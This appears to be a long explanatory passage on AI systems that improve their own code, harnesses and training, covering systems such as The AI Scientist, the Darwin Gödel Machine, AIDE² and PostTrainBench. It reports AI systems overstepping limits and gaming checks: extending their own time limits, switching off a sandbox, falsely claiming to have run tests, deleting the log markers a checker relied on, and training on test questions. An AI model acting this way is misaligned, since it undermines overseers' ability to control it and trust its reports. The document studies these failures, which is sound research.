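Some of the higher scores were misleading. The researchers retested the evolved programs for programming contest problems on hidden cases and found that two of the four systems had overfitted to the visible cases on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve raised its score on the visible cases while its result on the hidden ones fell by 1,610 rating points.

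### Automating the whole paper

Autoresearch begins with a working program and a number to reduce. Sakana AI's The AI Scientist, first released in August 2024, goes all the way from an idea to a reviewed paper. People gave the first version a small working program for each research area. A language model then went through these stages:

1. It proposed ideas and searched a database of papers to check whether they were new.
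2. It edited the program to test an idea, using the error messages when the program crashed.
3. It ran up to five rounds of experiments and plotted the results.
4. It wrote a paper and added references.
5. It reviewed the paper and gave it a score, as a conference reviewer would.

Each paper cost about $15. In some runs, when an experiment exceeded its time limit, the system tried to extend the limit in the code instead of making the experiment faster.

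Joeran Beel and colleagues tested the first version independently in early 2025. Five of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. Its novelty check was unreliable and labelled some well-known techniques as original. The papers it wrote typically cited only five sources, most of them old.

A second version, released in April 2025, no longer needed a starting program. With the organisers' permission, Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading AI conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. They gave one paper 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew it as agreed. The other two scored too low to be accepted. *Nature* published a paper on The AI Scientist in March 2026.

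The workshop result is real but modest. Sakana's staff chose the three papers from a larger number, and workshops of this kind accept well over half of their submissions, compared with less than a third at the main conference. The accepted paper reported a legitimate negative result. Peer review is also a much weaker evaluator than bits per byte, because reviewers judge whether a paper is convincing and rarely repeat its experiments.

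### Do good ideas survive testing?

A Stanford team found a similar problem with judging ideas before anyone tests them. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked 49 researchers to write research proposals about language models, and had a language model write proposals on the same topics. Other experts, who did not know which proposals came from the model, rated its ideas as more novel, with an average of 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84 for the researchers' ideas. But of 4,000 ideas the model generated on a topic, only about 200 were different from one another.

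The team then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea from either the model or a human to carry out. Each spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. When experts reviewed the results, scores for both novelty and effectiveness had fallen significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas. The model's lead had disappeared, and the human ideas were now ahead on several measures, though 43 projects are too few to establish which ideas were better.

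These experiments used models from 2024, so they are poor evidence about what current models can think of, but they are better evidence that even experts cannot reliably pick out good ideas by reading them. Being able to pick them out matters most when experiments take a long time. At autoresearch's success rate, an agent needs about 35 attempts for each improvement, which takes about three hours if each experiment lasts five minutes and eight months if each lasts a week.

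In *Automating AI Research*, Clark argues that AI may be able to automate its own development without radical new ideas. He thinks the field mostly advances when people enlarge a system that works, see what breaks and fix it. Agents are already good at much of this engineering. The argument is plausible for steady progress, but Clark accepts that progress would be slower without original ideas. He notes that writing kernels is unusually well suited to AI because it is easy to check whether a new kernel is faster.

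### What the loop leaves unchanged

The scheduling formula, the faster kernel and the 20 changes to nanochat are all improvements to a product. In the loop at the start of this section, `model.propose` and the code around it are the same in the last round as in the first. AlphaEvolve is a small exception because it can also evolve some of the instructions in its own prompts, and its results on matrix multiplication were worse without this feature. But people wrote the rest of its search procedure.

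Karpathy improved the autoresearch procedure between the first and second rounds by rewriting `program.md` to send the agent to modded-nanogpt. He suggests that researchers could keep revising this file to find the instructions that produce the fastest progress. An agent could try this too, but testing its revisions would be slow. Comparing two versions of `train.py` takes ten minutes, while comparing two versions of `program.md` takes at least two nights of experiments. With one success in every 35 attempts, a night of 100 experiments produces about three improvements on average but could easily produce one or five by chance, so it would take many nights to find out whether the new instructions were better.

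## Does an agent that rewrites its own code get better at rewriting it?

Agents that rewrite their own code get better at programming and research tasks. It is much less certain that they also get better at rewriting themselves. A 2025 experiment suggests they do, but a harder test in 2026 was too small to be conclusive.

Unlike AlphaEvolve and autoresearch, the systems described here try to improve their own code. Their language models don't change, so any gains come from changes to the harness.

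### An improver that improves itself

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) starts with an "improver", a short program that takes some code and a way of scoring it. The improver prompts a language model for several better versions and returns the one that scores highest. Since the improver is also code, it can take itself as input.

To do this, it needs a score for improvers. Zelikman and colleagues let an improver work on a set of tasks and averaged the results:

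*score of improver I = average of u(I(s)) over all tasks*

Here s is the starting solution to a task, I(s) is the solution after the improver has worked on it, and u measures how good a solution is. In each round, the current improver rewrites its own code to raise this average, and the result becomes the improver for the next round.

The main task was to work out a hidden rule from examples. Each example was a string of ten bits, labeled by whether a secret subset of the bits contained an odd number of ones. A few labels were wrong. With GPT-4, the average score on new examples rose over the first three rounds. With GPT-3.5 it fell, and only 12% of the 25 runs gained at least 3%. The improver also got worse with Mixtral, an open model.

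GPT-3.5 often generated reasonable ideas but wrote code that was too simple or wrong. One of its strategies replaced random pieces of text in a program, which did little harm to short solutions but damaged longer code, including the improver's own.

GPT-4 wrote improvers that used well-known search methods, such as keeping several good candidates instead of one. One of these improvers also beat the original on five other tasks without further changes. It scored 75.1% on a logic puzzle, compared with 21.2% for the original, but on a problem about placing facilities the score rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%.

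The improver had therefore become better at improving other programs but, as Zelikman and colleagues point out, not necessarily at improving itself. They could have tested this by giving both improvers the same code to rewrite, but they did not.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the idea to a complete coding agent. They took the name from Schmidhuber's machine but replaced its proofs with tests. The first agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools. One ran commands, and the other could view files but could change a file only by overwriting all of it. Each round had five steps:

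1. The system picked a parent from an archive of agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the log of a task the parent had failed and suggested one general improvement.
3. The parent made the change in a copy of its own code, which produced a child.
4. The child attempted 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it could still edit code. The strongest children attempted 200 in total.
5. Every child that could still edit code joined the archive, even if it had scored lower than its parent.

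The chance of an agent becoming a parent was proportional to this weight:

*weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)*

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of working children it already had. The weight rises with α and falls with n. An agent that solved 50% of its tasks and had four children would have a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. An agent that solved 40% and had no children would have a weight of 0.27 and be nearly three times as likely to be chosen.

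After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects, up from 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves an editing tool that could replace a single passage, and had begun to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The details of such changes mattered a great deal, as two agents in the archive that had both set out to make finer edits possible scored 23.3% and 40.5%.

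Some of the gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the best one solved 59.5%. But the agent that evolved on Polyglot raised the same model's score on that benchmark only from 35.6% to 36.8%. The SWE-bench results therefore give much stronger support to Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the improvements generalise across models.

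### Did better agents make better rewrites?

A rising score alone does not answer this question, so Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every rewrite | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

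The Polyglot figures here come from a sample of 50 tasks, which is why the full system scores higher than it did on the whole test.

Without the archive there was almost no progress, because every bad rewrite became the starting point for the next. Only the version in which the first agent made every rewrite bears on recursion. Its agents improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. Just 32.5% of the children it produced could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. This is evidence that the rewritten agents had become better at rewriting, which makes sense because an agent that can replace one line without overwriting the whole file is less likely to break its own code.

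The full system may have done better partly because it used more compute. One run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the version with a fixed rewriter, although both had the same number of rounds. A lucky run is an unlikely explanation on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system gave similar results, averaging 40.7%. Because o1 suggested what to change, the comparison tests only whether agents became better at carrying out changes.

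The first agent was also deliberately crude. Becoming a better rewriter than an agent that can only overwrite whole files is a low bar.

### Choosing parents and changing the test

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Schmidhuber helped to develop, chooses parents differently. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, explain that an agent's own success rate is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. The Huxley machine therefore pools the results of an agent and all its descendants:

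*clade metaproductivity = successes / (successes + failures)*

A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 50 of 100 tasks and its children solve 90 of 300, while agent B solves 40 of 100 and its children solve 150 of 300. A itself scores higher, but the Huxley machine favours B because B's clade solves 47.5% of its tasks, compared with 35% for A's.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system can only estimate that value from a limited number of tests. The measure is closer to what we want to know than an agent's own score, but it combines B's skill at editing with the quality of the code its children inherit.

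The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its archive and its rule for choosing parents fixed, but other systems let agents rewrite more of themselves. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) starts with an agent that can change its tools, helper agents and even oversight mechanisms. Gödel Agent patches its code while running, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Gödel Agent and a later system, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to make changes.

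*Hyperagents* (2026) describes a system that, without being told to, started measuring its own performance and storing knowledge for later generations. The developers found these features by reading through the changes the system had made to itself, and concluded that it "is improving its own ability to improve". The features could well help, but finding them is weaker evidence than directly comparing the rewrites that old and new versions make.

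In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, Iacob argues that a fixed test limits how far an agent can improve. His team's system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, evolves AI reviewers alongside the agents they judge. The search runs in stages, and the reviewer stays fixed during each one. At the end of a stage, a new reviewer replaces the old one only if the new one agrees better with a fixed set of trusted answers, such as human decisions to accept or reject a piece of code. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer.

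On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, the best agent from this search solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator. Both used GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting, and the model scored 68.8% with a basic harness. On Polyglot the advantage was smaller, 71.7% compared with 69.9%.

The results are harder to interpret where no objective test exists. A panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by the system's best writer, compared with 21.8% for the fixed-evaluator search. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen system itself, and no human reviewed the papers. In mathematics, the best agent had a higher average mark than a human-designed proof-writing system, but fewer of its proofs earned full marks. Cambridge describes the work as preliminary. It shows that a changing evaluator can keep a search making progress for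 longer, but not that the agents become better at rewriting themselves.

### Cheating by rewriting the code

EURISKO's rule H59 raised its own worth by claiming credit for other rules' discoveries. Self-rewriting agents have more ways to cheat, because they can change code that the evaluator relies on.

The Self-Taught Optimizer once reported an accuracy of over 1,000% because an improved program returned its predictions in an unexpected format and the scoring code miscounted them. The improvers were also supposed to limit their calls to the language model. When nothing enforced the limit, improvers that ignored it did better, so the loop selected them.

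Zelikman and colleagues also measured how often models switched off a sandbox, which restricts what a program can do. GPT-4 did so in 0.42% of 10,000 rewrites and GPT-3.5 in 0.12%. An explicit warning did not reduce the rate. The models' comments gave reasons such as efficiency, and nothing in their plans suggested malice. Even a rate below 1% is a problem in a loop that makes thousands of rewrites, especially if the unsafe ones score higher.

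The clearest case comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine. With very long inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes claimed to have used tools when it had not, for example by writing that it had run the tests and they had all passed. Zhang and colleagues had the Darwin Gödel Machine work on this problem. Their code added special markers to the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool call, and the agent lost points.

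One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 legitimately. Its ancestors had learned to detect invented tool calls and delete them from the output. Another got a perfect score after only two rewrites by removing the log markers that the checker looked for, although it had been instructed not to change them. The model could still invent tool calls, but the checker could no longer detect them. The agents couldn't see the checker's code, and Zhang and colleagues found that cheating was more common when they could. Hiding the code helped, but it didn't prevent cheating because the agents still controlled the log that the checker read.

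### AIDE²: an agent that improves research agents

AIDE², which Weco AI presented in September 2026, addresses two weaknesses of the earlier experiments. It uses scores hidden from the rewritten agent to decide which rewrites to keep, and it gives every agent the same budget.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code for a task and a public score to improve. It edits the code, runs it, reads the score and tries again until it has spent a fixed dollar budget on the language model and experiments. It then submits one solution. The tasks involve training models, solving contest-style optimisation problems, and improving other agents' harnesses.

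In the outer loop, a second agent reads the code and grades of the research agents tried so far and rewrites the best one. The grade of a research agent a is

*g(a) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T*

where T is the number of tasks and r₁ is how well the agent's solution to task 1 does on private data. AIDE² runs each task several times and averages the scores. A rewrite replaces the current best agent only if its grade is higher.

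About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public scores. A loop that relied on those scores instead of the private data would have accepted them.

The research agents used Gemini 3 Flash, and the outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7. The first research agent was a simplified version of an older Weco product. For comparison, Srikanth and colleagues also graded Weco's current research agent, which its engineers had spent two years developing.

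In eight days the outer agent made 99 proposals, and AIDE² accepted seven of them, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the human-built agent's 0.749. AIDE² accepted only two and four rewrites in two other runs, so this run may have been lucky. Weco sells research agents, so it benefits from good results.

### What the rewrites changed

The first agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and favours those that have worked well. Every fifth step, it tries a different strategy on the best solution so far, which helps when one line of work has stalled.

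The first agent also put its full history into most prompts, and some runs stopped when a prompt exceeded the model's limit. The final agent uses a short summary instead. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 times shorter on one benchmark and about 50 times shorter on two others. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget pays for more experiments. The final agent also adds recent error messages to the prompt if at least 15% of its attempts have crashed.

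One rule in the new code was meant to keep the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but it never changed which solution the agent chose. Another change repaired a scoring script that stopped scoring a whole task if a single test case failed. The repair was sensible, but it means the agent's code could affect its own evaluation, and part of the rise in the grade may come from the repaired script.

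That repair can't explain results on tests outside the loop. Srikanth and colleagues used four such tests: ALE-Bench (programming contest problems), MLE-Bench (machine learning competitions), FML-Bench (research code) and WeatherBench 2 (improving a physics-based weather model). Higher scores are better on all four, and the figures after ± are standard errors.

| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
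|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Agent from step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Agent from step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent clearly beat the simple agent AIDE² started from on ALE-Bench, MLE-Bench and FML-Bench. It clearly beat the human-built agent only on ALE-Bench, where the human-built agent did no better than the starting agent. The final and human-built agents were level on FML-Bench and close on MLE-Bench. The weather result is striking because the loop had never included a similar task, but it comes from one task and three runs per agent.

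A good harness can partly make up for a weaker model. With a budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 on ALE-Bench in the final harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 in the first harness. On MLE-Bench, though, the final harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

Reward hacking also fell, although the grade did not measure it. The agents had to speed up kernels, much as AlphaEvolve did for Gemini. Srikanth and colleagues then put each kernel into a real training program and counted it as reward hacking if it had seemed faster on its own but then crashed or lost more than half of its speedup. The rate was 55% for the first agent, 39% for the one from step 47 and 32% for the final agent.

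These percentages correspond to 21, 15 and 12 of only 38 cases. The human-built agent had 39%, so the final agent beat it by three cases. The definition also counts kernels that disappoint in real use without any attempt to game the test. The fall from 21 to 12 is encouraging, but it may partly reflect more reliable kernels rather than less gaming.

### The ignition test

The human-built outer agent made all 99 proposals in the main run. Each accepted rewrite became the code that the outer agent edited next, but no rewrite took over the editing. The main run therefore produced better research agents, but it cannot show whether they are also better at improving agents.

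Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately in what they call the ignition test. They reasoned that self-improvement can accelerate only if a new agent drives the outer loop better than the agent that discovered it. They took the agent from step 47 and compared two arrangements:

- The agent from step 47 rewrites research agents, starting with a copy of itself.
- The human-built agent rewrites research agents, starting with the same copy.

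Each arrangement had three runs of 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780 with the new agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-built one. Srikanth and colleagues conclude that they can't say which is better.

They are right. If final grades typically differ by about 0.01 from one run to another, the averages of two groups of three runs would differ by about 0.008 through chance alone, four times the gap they found. So the new agent might be noticeably better or worse at the job.

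Only the rewritten agent's speed hinted that it was better at making improvements. Its runs came close to their final level after about 20 steps on average, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent, and a better improver might well show its advantage first through speed. But accepted rewrites in the main run came 4 to 22 steps apart, so a few lucky early finds could produce a 20-step lead in an average of three runs.

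A decisive version would need many more runs, about 63 per arrangement, to detect a true difference of 0.005 four times out of five if grades vary as in the example above. The main run took eight days for 100 steps, so 126 runs of 50 steps would take about 500 days in total, although many could run at once. The final agents would also need testing on the outside benchmarks, because a higher grade might only reflect a better fit to the selection tasks.

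More runs alone might not reveal a difference between the two arrangements. Both finished near 0.78, as did the main run, and that may be about as high as Gemini 3 Flash can score on these tasks within the budget, whatever the harness. If so, even a much better improver would finish at the same level. Harder tasks or a weaker starting agent would leave more room for a difference to appear.

Another useful test would be to have the first research agent run the outer loop. Matching the human-built agent could mean that the agent from step 47 had learned a great deal about rewriting agents, or that almost any harness does this job equally well when Claude Opus 4.7 makes the suggestions. Only a comparison with the first agent would distinguish these explanations. The Darwin Gödel Machine's control run made that kind of comparison and found an improvement, but it did not hold costs equal.

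Even a clear win would establish only one step of recursion. Showing that the gains continue would require the winning agent to run the outer loop itself and discover an agent that runs it even better.

### What stayed fixed

AIDE² could rewrite nearly everything in the research agent's harness. The selection tasks, the budgets, the rule that the highest grade wins, and the weights of both language models stayed the same.

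The model's weights may be the most important of these limits. The Self-Taught Optimizer started from the same code with both models, but its improvers got better with GPT-4 and worse with GPT-3.5. A harness can help a model make better use of what it has learned, but teaching it something lasting requires training to change its weights.

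## Can AI systems train better AI systems?

AI systems can improve a model's weights with training data they write themselves, and agents now carry out whole training runs on other models. No published system has produced a better successor to itself without human help.

### Learning from checked answers

A model can learn from its own output if a checker picks out the successful attempts. The model could already produce everything in that output, so the new information comes from the checker. For example, if a model solves a type of problem one time in five, training it on those successes makes success more common.

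STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, made this method well known in 2022. Eric Zelikman, who later worked on the Self-Taught Optimizer, and his colleagues started with a language model and a set of questions with known answers:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question.
2. A program keeps the solutions whose answers are correct.
3. For the other questions, the program reveals the correct answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it. It keeps this reasoning too, without the hint, if it ends at the right answer.
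4. Training adjusts the original model's weights to make the kept solutions more probable.
5. The newly trained model goes back to step 1, and the cycle repeats until scores stop rising.

On a test of common-sense questions, a model with 6 billion weights scored 36.6% when given only a few worked examples and 72.5% after training with STaR. A version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger, trained to give the answers directly, scored 73.0%. On arithmetic word problems, the smaller model's score rose only from 3.1% to 10.7%.

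Each round helps the next, because a better model solves more questions and so produces more training data. The method never changes, and the checker tests only final answers. The common-sense test had five options per question, so a random guess passed the check one time in five, along with any bad reasoning that led to it. Chen and colleagues describe later methods that score each step of the reasoning, but labels for each step are much more expensive to produce.

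### Training without an answer key

Most requests people make of a language model have no single correct answer to check the reply against. In 2024, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta tried using a model's own judgments to train it. Their "self-rewarding" model wrote several replies to each request and scored them, and the researchers then trained it to favour the best reply over the worst. A separate AI judge preferred the first version's replies to GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9% of the time, rising to 15.4% for the second version and 20.4% for the third. The model also became slightly better at judging, agreeing with human rankings 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%.

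However, its replies more than doubled in length over the same three versions, and AI judges tend to prefer longer answers, so part of the gain may come from length. Huxiu reports that in a follow-up called Meta-Rewarding, where the model also judged its own judgments, the scores it gave those judgments drifted upwards.

R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues released in 2025, does without human-written problems as well. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes mathematics problems. Another copy, the Solver, answers each one ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label for training. The Challenger's reward depends on p, the share of the Solver's answers that match the label:

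*reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|*

The Challenger receives the full reward of 1 for a problem on which half the Solver's answers agree, but only 0.2 for one with 90% agreement. This pushes it towards problems that are difficult but not hopeless for the Solver.

For a model with 8 billion weights, the average mathematics score rose from 49.2 to 53.4 in the first round, but two more rounds brought it only to 54.7. Meanwhile, the share of correct labels fell from 79% to 63%. The Challenger's problems had become harder, and the most common answer, which was used as the label, is more often wrong on hard problems.

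SEAL, a 2025 system from MIT, comes closer to making a model better at improving itself. The model reads a passage and writes study notes about it. A program trains a copy of the model on those notes, then tests the copy on questions about the passage without showing it the text. The notes that led to good answers become training examples, so the model learns to write better training data for itself.

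After training on the passage alone, the model answered 33.5% of questions correctly. Adding its first notes raised this to 39.7%. After two rounds of learning to write notes, it reached 47.0%, slightly more than the 46.3% it achieved with notes by the much larger GPT-4.1. Further rounds brought diminishing returns. The model also tended to forget earlier passages as it learned new ones, which is a serious problem for a system meant to accumulate improvements.

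### Why the checker matters more than the generator

Some invented numbers show why R-Zero's falling label quality is such a problem. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of correct solutions, and we vary how often the model is right and how often the checker accepts wrong solutions.

| Model's solutions that are correct | Wrong solutions the checker accepts | Accepted solutions that are correct |
|---|---|---|
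| 20% | 1% | 96% |
| 20% | 30% | 44% |
| 40% | 30% | 68% |

A weak model with a strict checker produces far cleaner training data than a model twice as good with a lax one. The weak model can make up for its low success rate by trying more often, but more attempts don't make up for a lax checker, because the same proportion of accepted solutions is still wrong.

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by reliability:

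1. Formal proof. A proof checker accepts only valid steps, so a system that trains by proving theorems can run for many rounds without learning from a false proof.
2. Execution. AlphaEvolve ran its programs and measured them. This is reliable as far as it goes, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong.
3. Learned judges. A language model acting as judge agrees with people about 80% of the time, but it favours long answers and its own writing.
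4. The model's own confidence or consistency, such as the majority vote in R-Zero. This is the cheapest signal and the easiest to game.

In their survey, the systems with the best evidence of self-improvement mostly use the more reliable kinds of evaluator. They call this a pattern they noticed, not a measured law. Cao and Yang observe that AI discovery has advanced fastest where checking is formal and automatic and takes few resources. Unfortunately, the most reliable evaluators also cover the fewest tasks; a proof checker, for example, can't assess whether a research question is worth asking.

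The Mirror Loop study, which Chen and colleagues describe, tested the bottom of the list by having models from three companies criticise and revise their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%. A single outside check in the third round raised it again. The study measured how much the text changed, not how much it improved, but a model that only rewords its answer isn't getting better.

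### How the loops fail

When a model judges its own answers, its judgments tend to share the mistakes in those answers. Chen and colleagues call this the self-confirming loop. In one study, rewards based on a model's confidence were too high for confident mistakes, so training reinforced them.

Loops can also lose variety, which Chen and colleagues call diversity collapse. In self-play like R-Zero's, the copy that writes problems may settle on a narrow type that reliably earns a reward, leaving the other copy little to learn. They call a third failure "frame lock-in", in which a loop keeps pursuing a goal or approach that is no longer useful. For example, records of earlier failures helped research agents work faster, but sometimes kept a capable agent from trying anything outside the previous approach. The loop's own score may not reveal this, because the agent can still do well by the old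 criterion.

An accurate checker makes improvement possible, but the training procedure can still damage the model. In a study of models learning to program, the reward depended on whether the code worked, yet the success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero.

### Model collapse

The remaining failure, model collapse, occurs when models train on text generated by earlier models and gradually lose the rarer parts of what people write. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a particular bird, and each new model trains only on 1,000 texts generated by the previous one. The chance that none of them mentions the bird is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, the new model doesn't learn about the bird, and its own texts won't mention it either. Even if every model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training texts, the bird has an 84% chance of vanishing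 within ten generations. Common topics survive, so the output can look normal for some time.

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that a small language model deteriorated when each generation was trained on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When they kept 10% of the original human text in every round, the model got only slightly worse.

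Keeping old data also helps. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared two policies mathematically in 2024, using linear regression, a much simpler method than a neural network. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error after n generations is n times the error after one. If the data accumulates, the error is at most

*1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²*

times the error after one generation. After ten generations, that is 1.55 instead of 10, and it never exceeds 1.65. The original data remains in the pool, and each new batch makes up a smaller share of it.

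This prevents runaway decline, but a model needs new information to improve. Checking provides some by separating good output from bad. However, if a model no longer produces an unusual kind of solution, the checker has no examples of it to accept, and only fresh data or deliberate exploration will bring it back.

Theory and practice conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a model degenerates if the share of outside information in its training falls towards zero. But no practical system has to train without any outside information, and nobody has established how much is enough.

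### Agents that train other models

In the methods described so far, people wrote the training procedure and the model supplied the data. An agent can also take over the engineer's job of choosing the data, writing the training code and deciding what to try next.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could carry out post-training, the stage that turns a model that has only learned to predict text into a useful assistant. Each agent got a small base model, a target test, and ten hours with one H100 chip and internet access, but no starting code. The study used four base models and seven tests, which covered mathematics, science, programming, function calling (writing correctly formatted requests to other software), health advice and creative writing.

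In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a model to program. It found a dataset online, wrote a filter to remove test questions and began training on 203,178 examples. That training attempt hit a time limit after almost six hours. Claude then cut the data to 20,000 examples and fixed an error that kept the trained model from loading. The trained model scored 37.3%, up from zero, and the run cost $4.62 in model fees.

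The first results appeared in March 2026. Clark reported newer ones in *Import AI 468* in August, including a score for Locus, a research system from the startup Intology.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5% |
| Base models shown a few worked examples | 18.1% |
| Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 5 | 34.1% |
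| Agent with Claude Fable 5 | 41.8% |
| Locus with Claude Opus 5 | 44.7% |
| Official versions from the base models' developers | 51.1% |

The early scores are less impressive than they look. Base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, and showing them a few examples fixes much of that without any training. Opus 4.6 beat this method by 5.1 points, entirely because of function calling. On the other six tests taken together, its ten hours of training did no better than the examples.

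That explanation doesn't account for the August scores. Even a perfect function-calling score would add only about seven points to the 18.1%, so Fable 5 must have taught the models much more than format.

The comparison with the official versions favours the agents, because an agent trains a separate model for each test, while a developer releases one model for every purpose. On the function-calling test, an agent raised one of Google's small models to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Rank and colleagues point out that such a specialised model is less useful in general. The same caution applies to a variant of the benchmark with a much larger budget, on which Locus used more than 4,000 hours of H100 time and scored 51.6%. Its models collectively beat the official version of one base model.

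Cheating also affects the scores. An AI judge looks for runs in which the agent trained on test questions or submitted someone else's model, and gives those runs the base model's score. It flagged 12 of the 84 runs by Opus 4.6, the best agent in March. In one case the agent had put test problems into the training data and renamed the functions. The judge may have missed subtler cases, although Intology reports that the benchmark's developers checked the Locus results for cheating.

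### What agents rarely change

AI4AI-Bench examines whether agents change the learning algorithm, the rule by which training turns data into new weights. According to Huxiu, most don't.

PostTrainBench shows the same habit in more detail. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Only agents using Claude models tried a second stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 33% of tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Agents wrote up to ten versions of a training script, but mostly revised the data and settings.

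These results don't show that agents can't invent a better training algorithm, since using a standard one is often the sensible choice with ten hours and one chip. Chen and colleagues mention systems built to search for new training algorithms, such as POISE. But an agent that only selects data and settings will depend on people for new methods, and those methods may limit how good its successors can become.

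### OpenAI's self-improvement index

OpenAI tests a wider range of research skills. Its July 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-5.6*, introduced an "RSI Index" on which GPT-5.5 scored 41.7% and the new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 57.9%. The announcement listed four tests alongside the index.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | Find and fix real bugs from OpenAI's experiments | 50.0% | 68.3% |
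| KernelGen 1P | Write fast kernels for OpenAI's own chips | 29.3% | 61.1% |
| NanoGPT | Shorten the training of a small language model | 2.65% | 9.69% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Post-train small models in five hours | 38.8% | 50.3% |

These scores average about 47% for Sol, but its index score is 57.9%, so the index is not their average. Huxiu notes that OpenAI has not published the full tasks, the weights or the formula. A score of 57.9% therefore doesn't mean that Sol can do 57.9% of AI research or is 57.9% of the way to recursive self-improvement.

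The individual tests are easier to interpret. The NanoGPT score is the share of training time saved, so Sol saved about a tenth, compared with 72% for the best human solution. PostTrainBench Lite measures how much of the gap between the base model and the official version an agent closes, so Sol's 50.3% isn't comparable with the scores in the previous table. The Lite version also leaves out the science, health and writing tests.

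GPT-6 has no comparable index figure. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, has no self-improvement results in its tables. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses five tests separately, adding machine learning competitions to the four above. Astra scored 78.05% on research debugging, or 32 of the 41 bugs, four more than Sol. These bugs had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix, so four more is useful, but the sample is small. Astra also beat Sol on NanoGPT. OpenAI cautions that this test doesn't show that a model can design and run full-scale pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

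None of the tests measures whether a model can decide what OpenAI should research next or produce a successor from start to finish. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts all the GPT-5.6 models below the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement, and Astra's debugging score was below the level OpenAI associates with that threshold. METR (2026) judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development.

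### A contribution or a successor?

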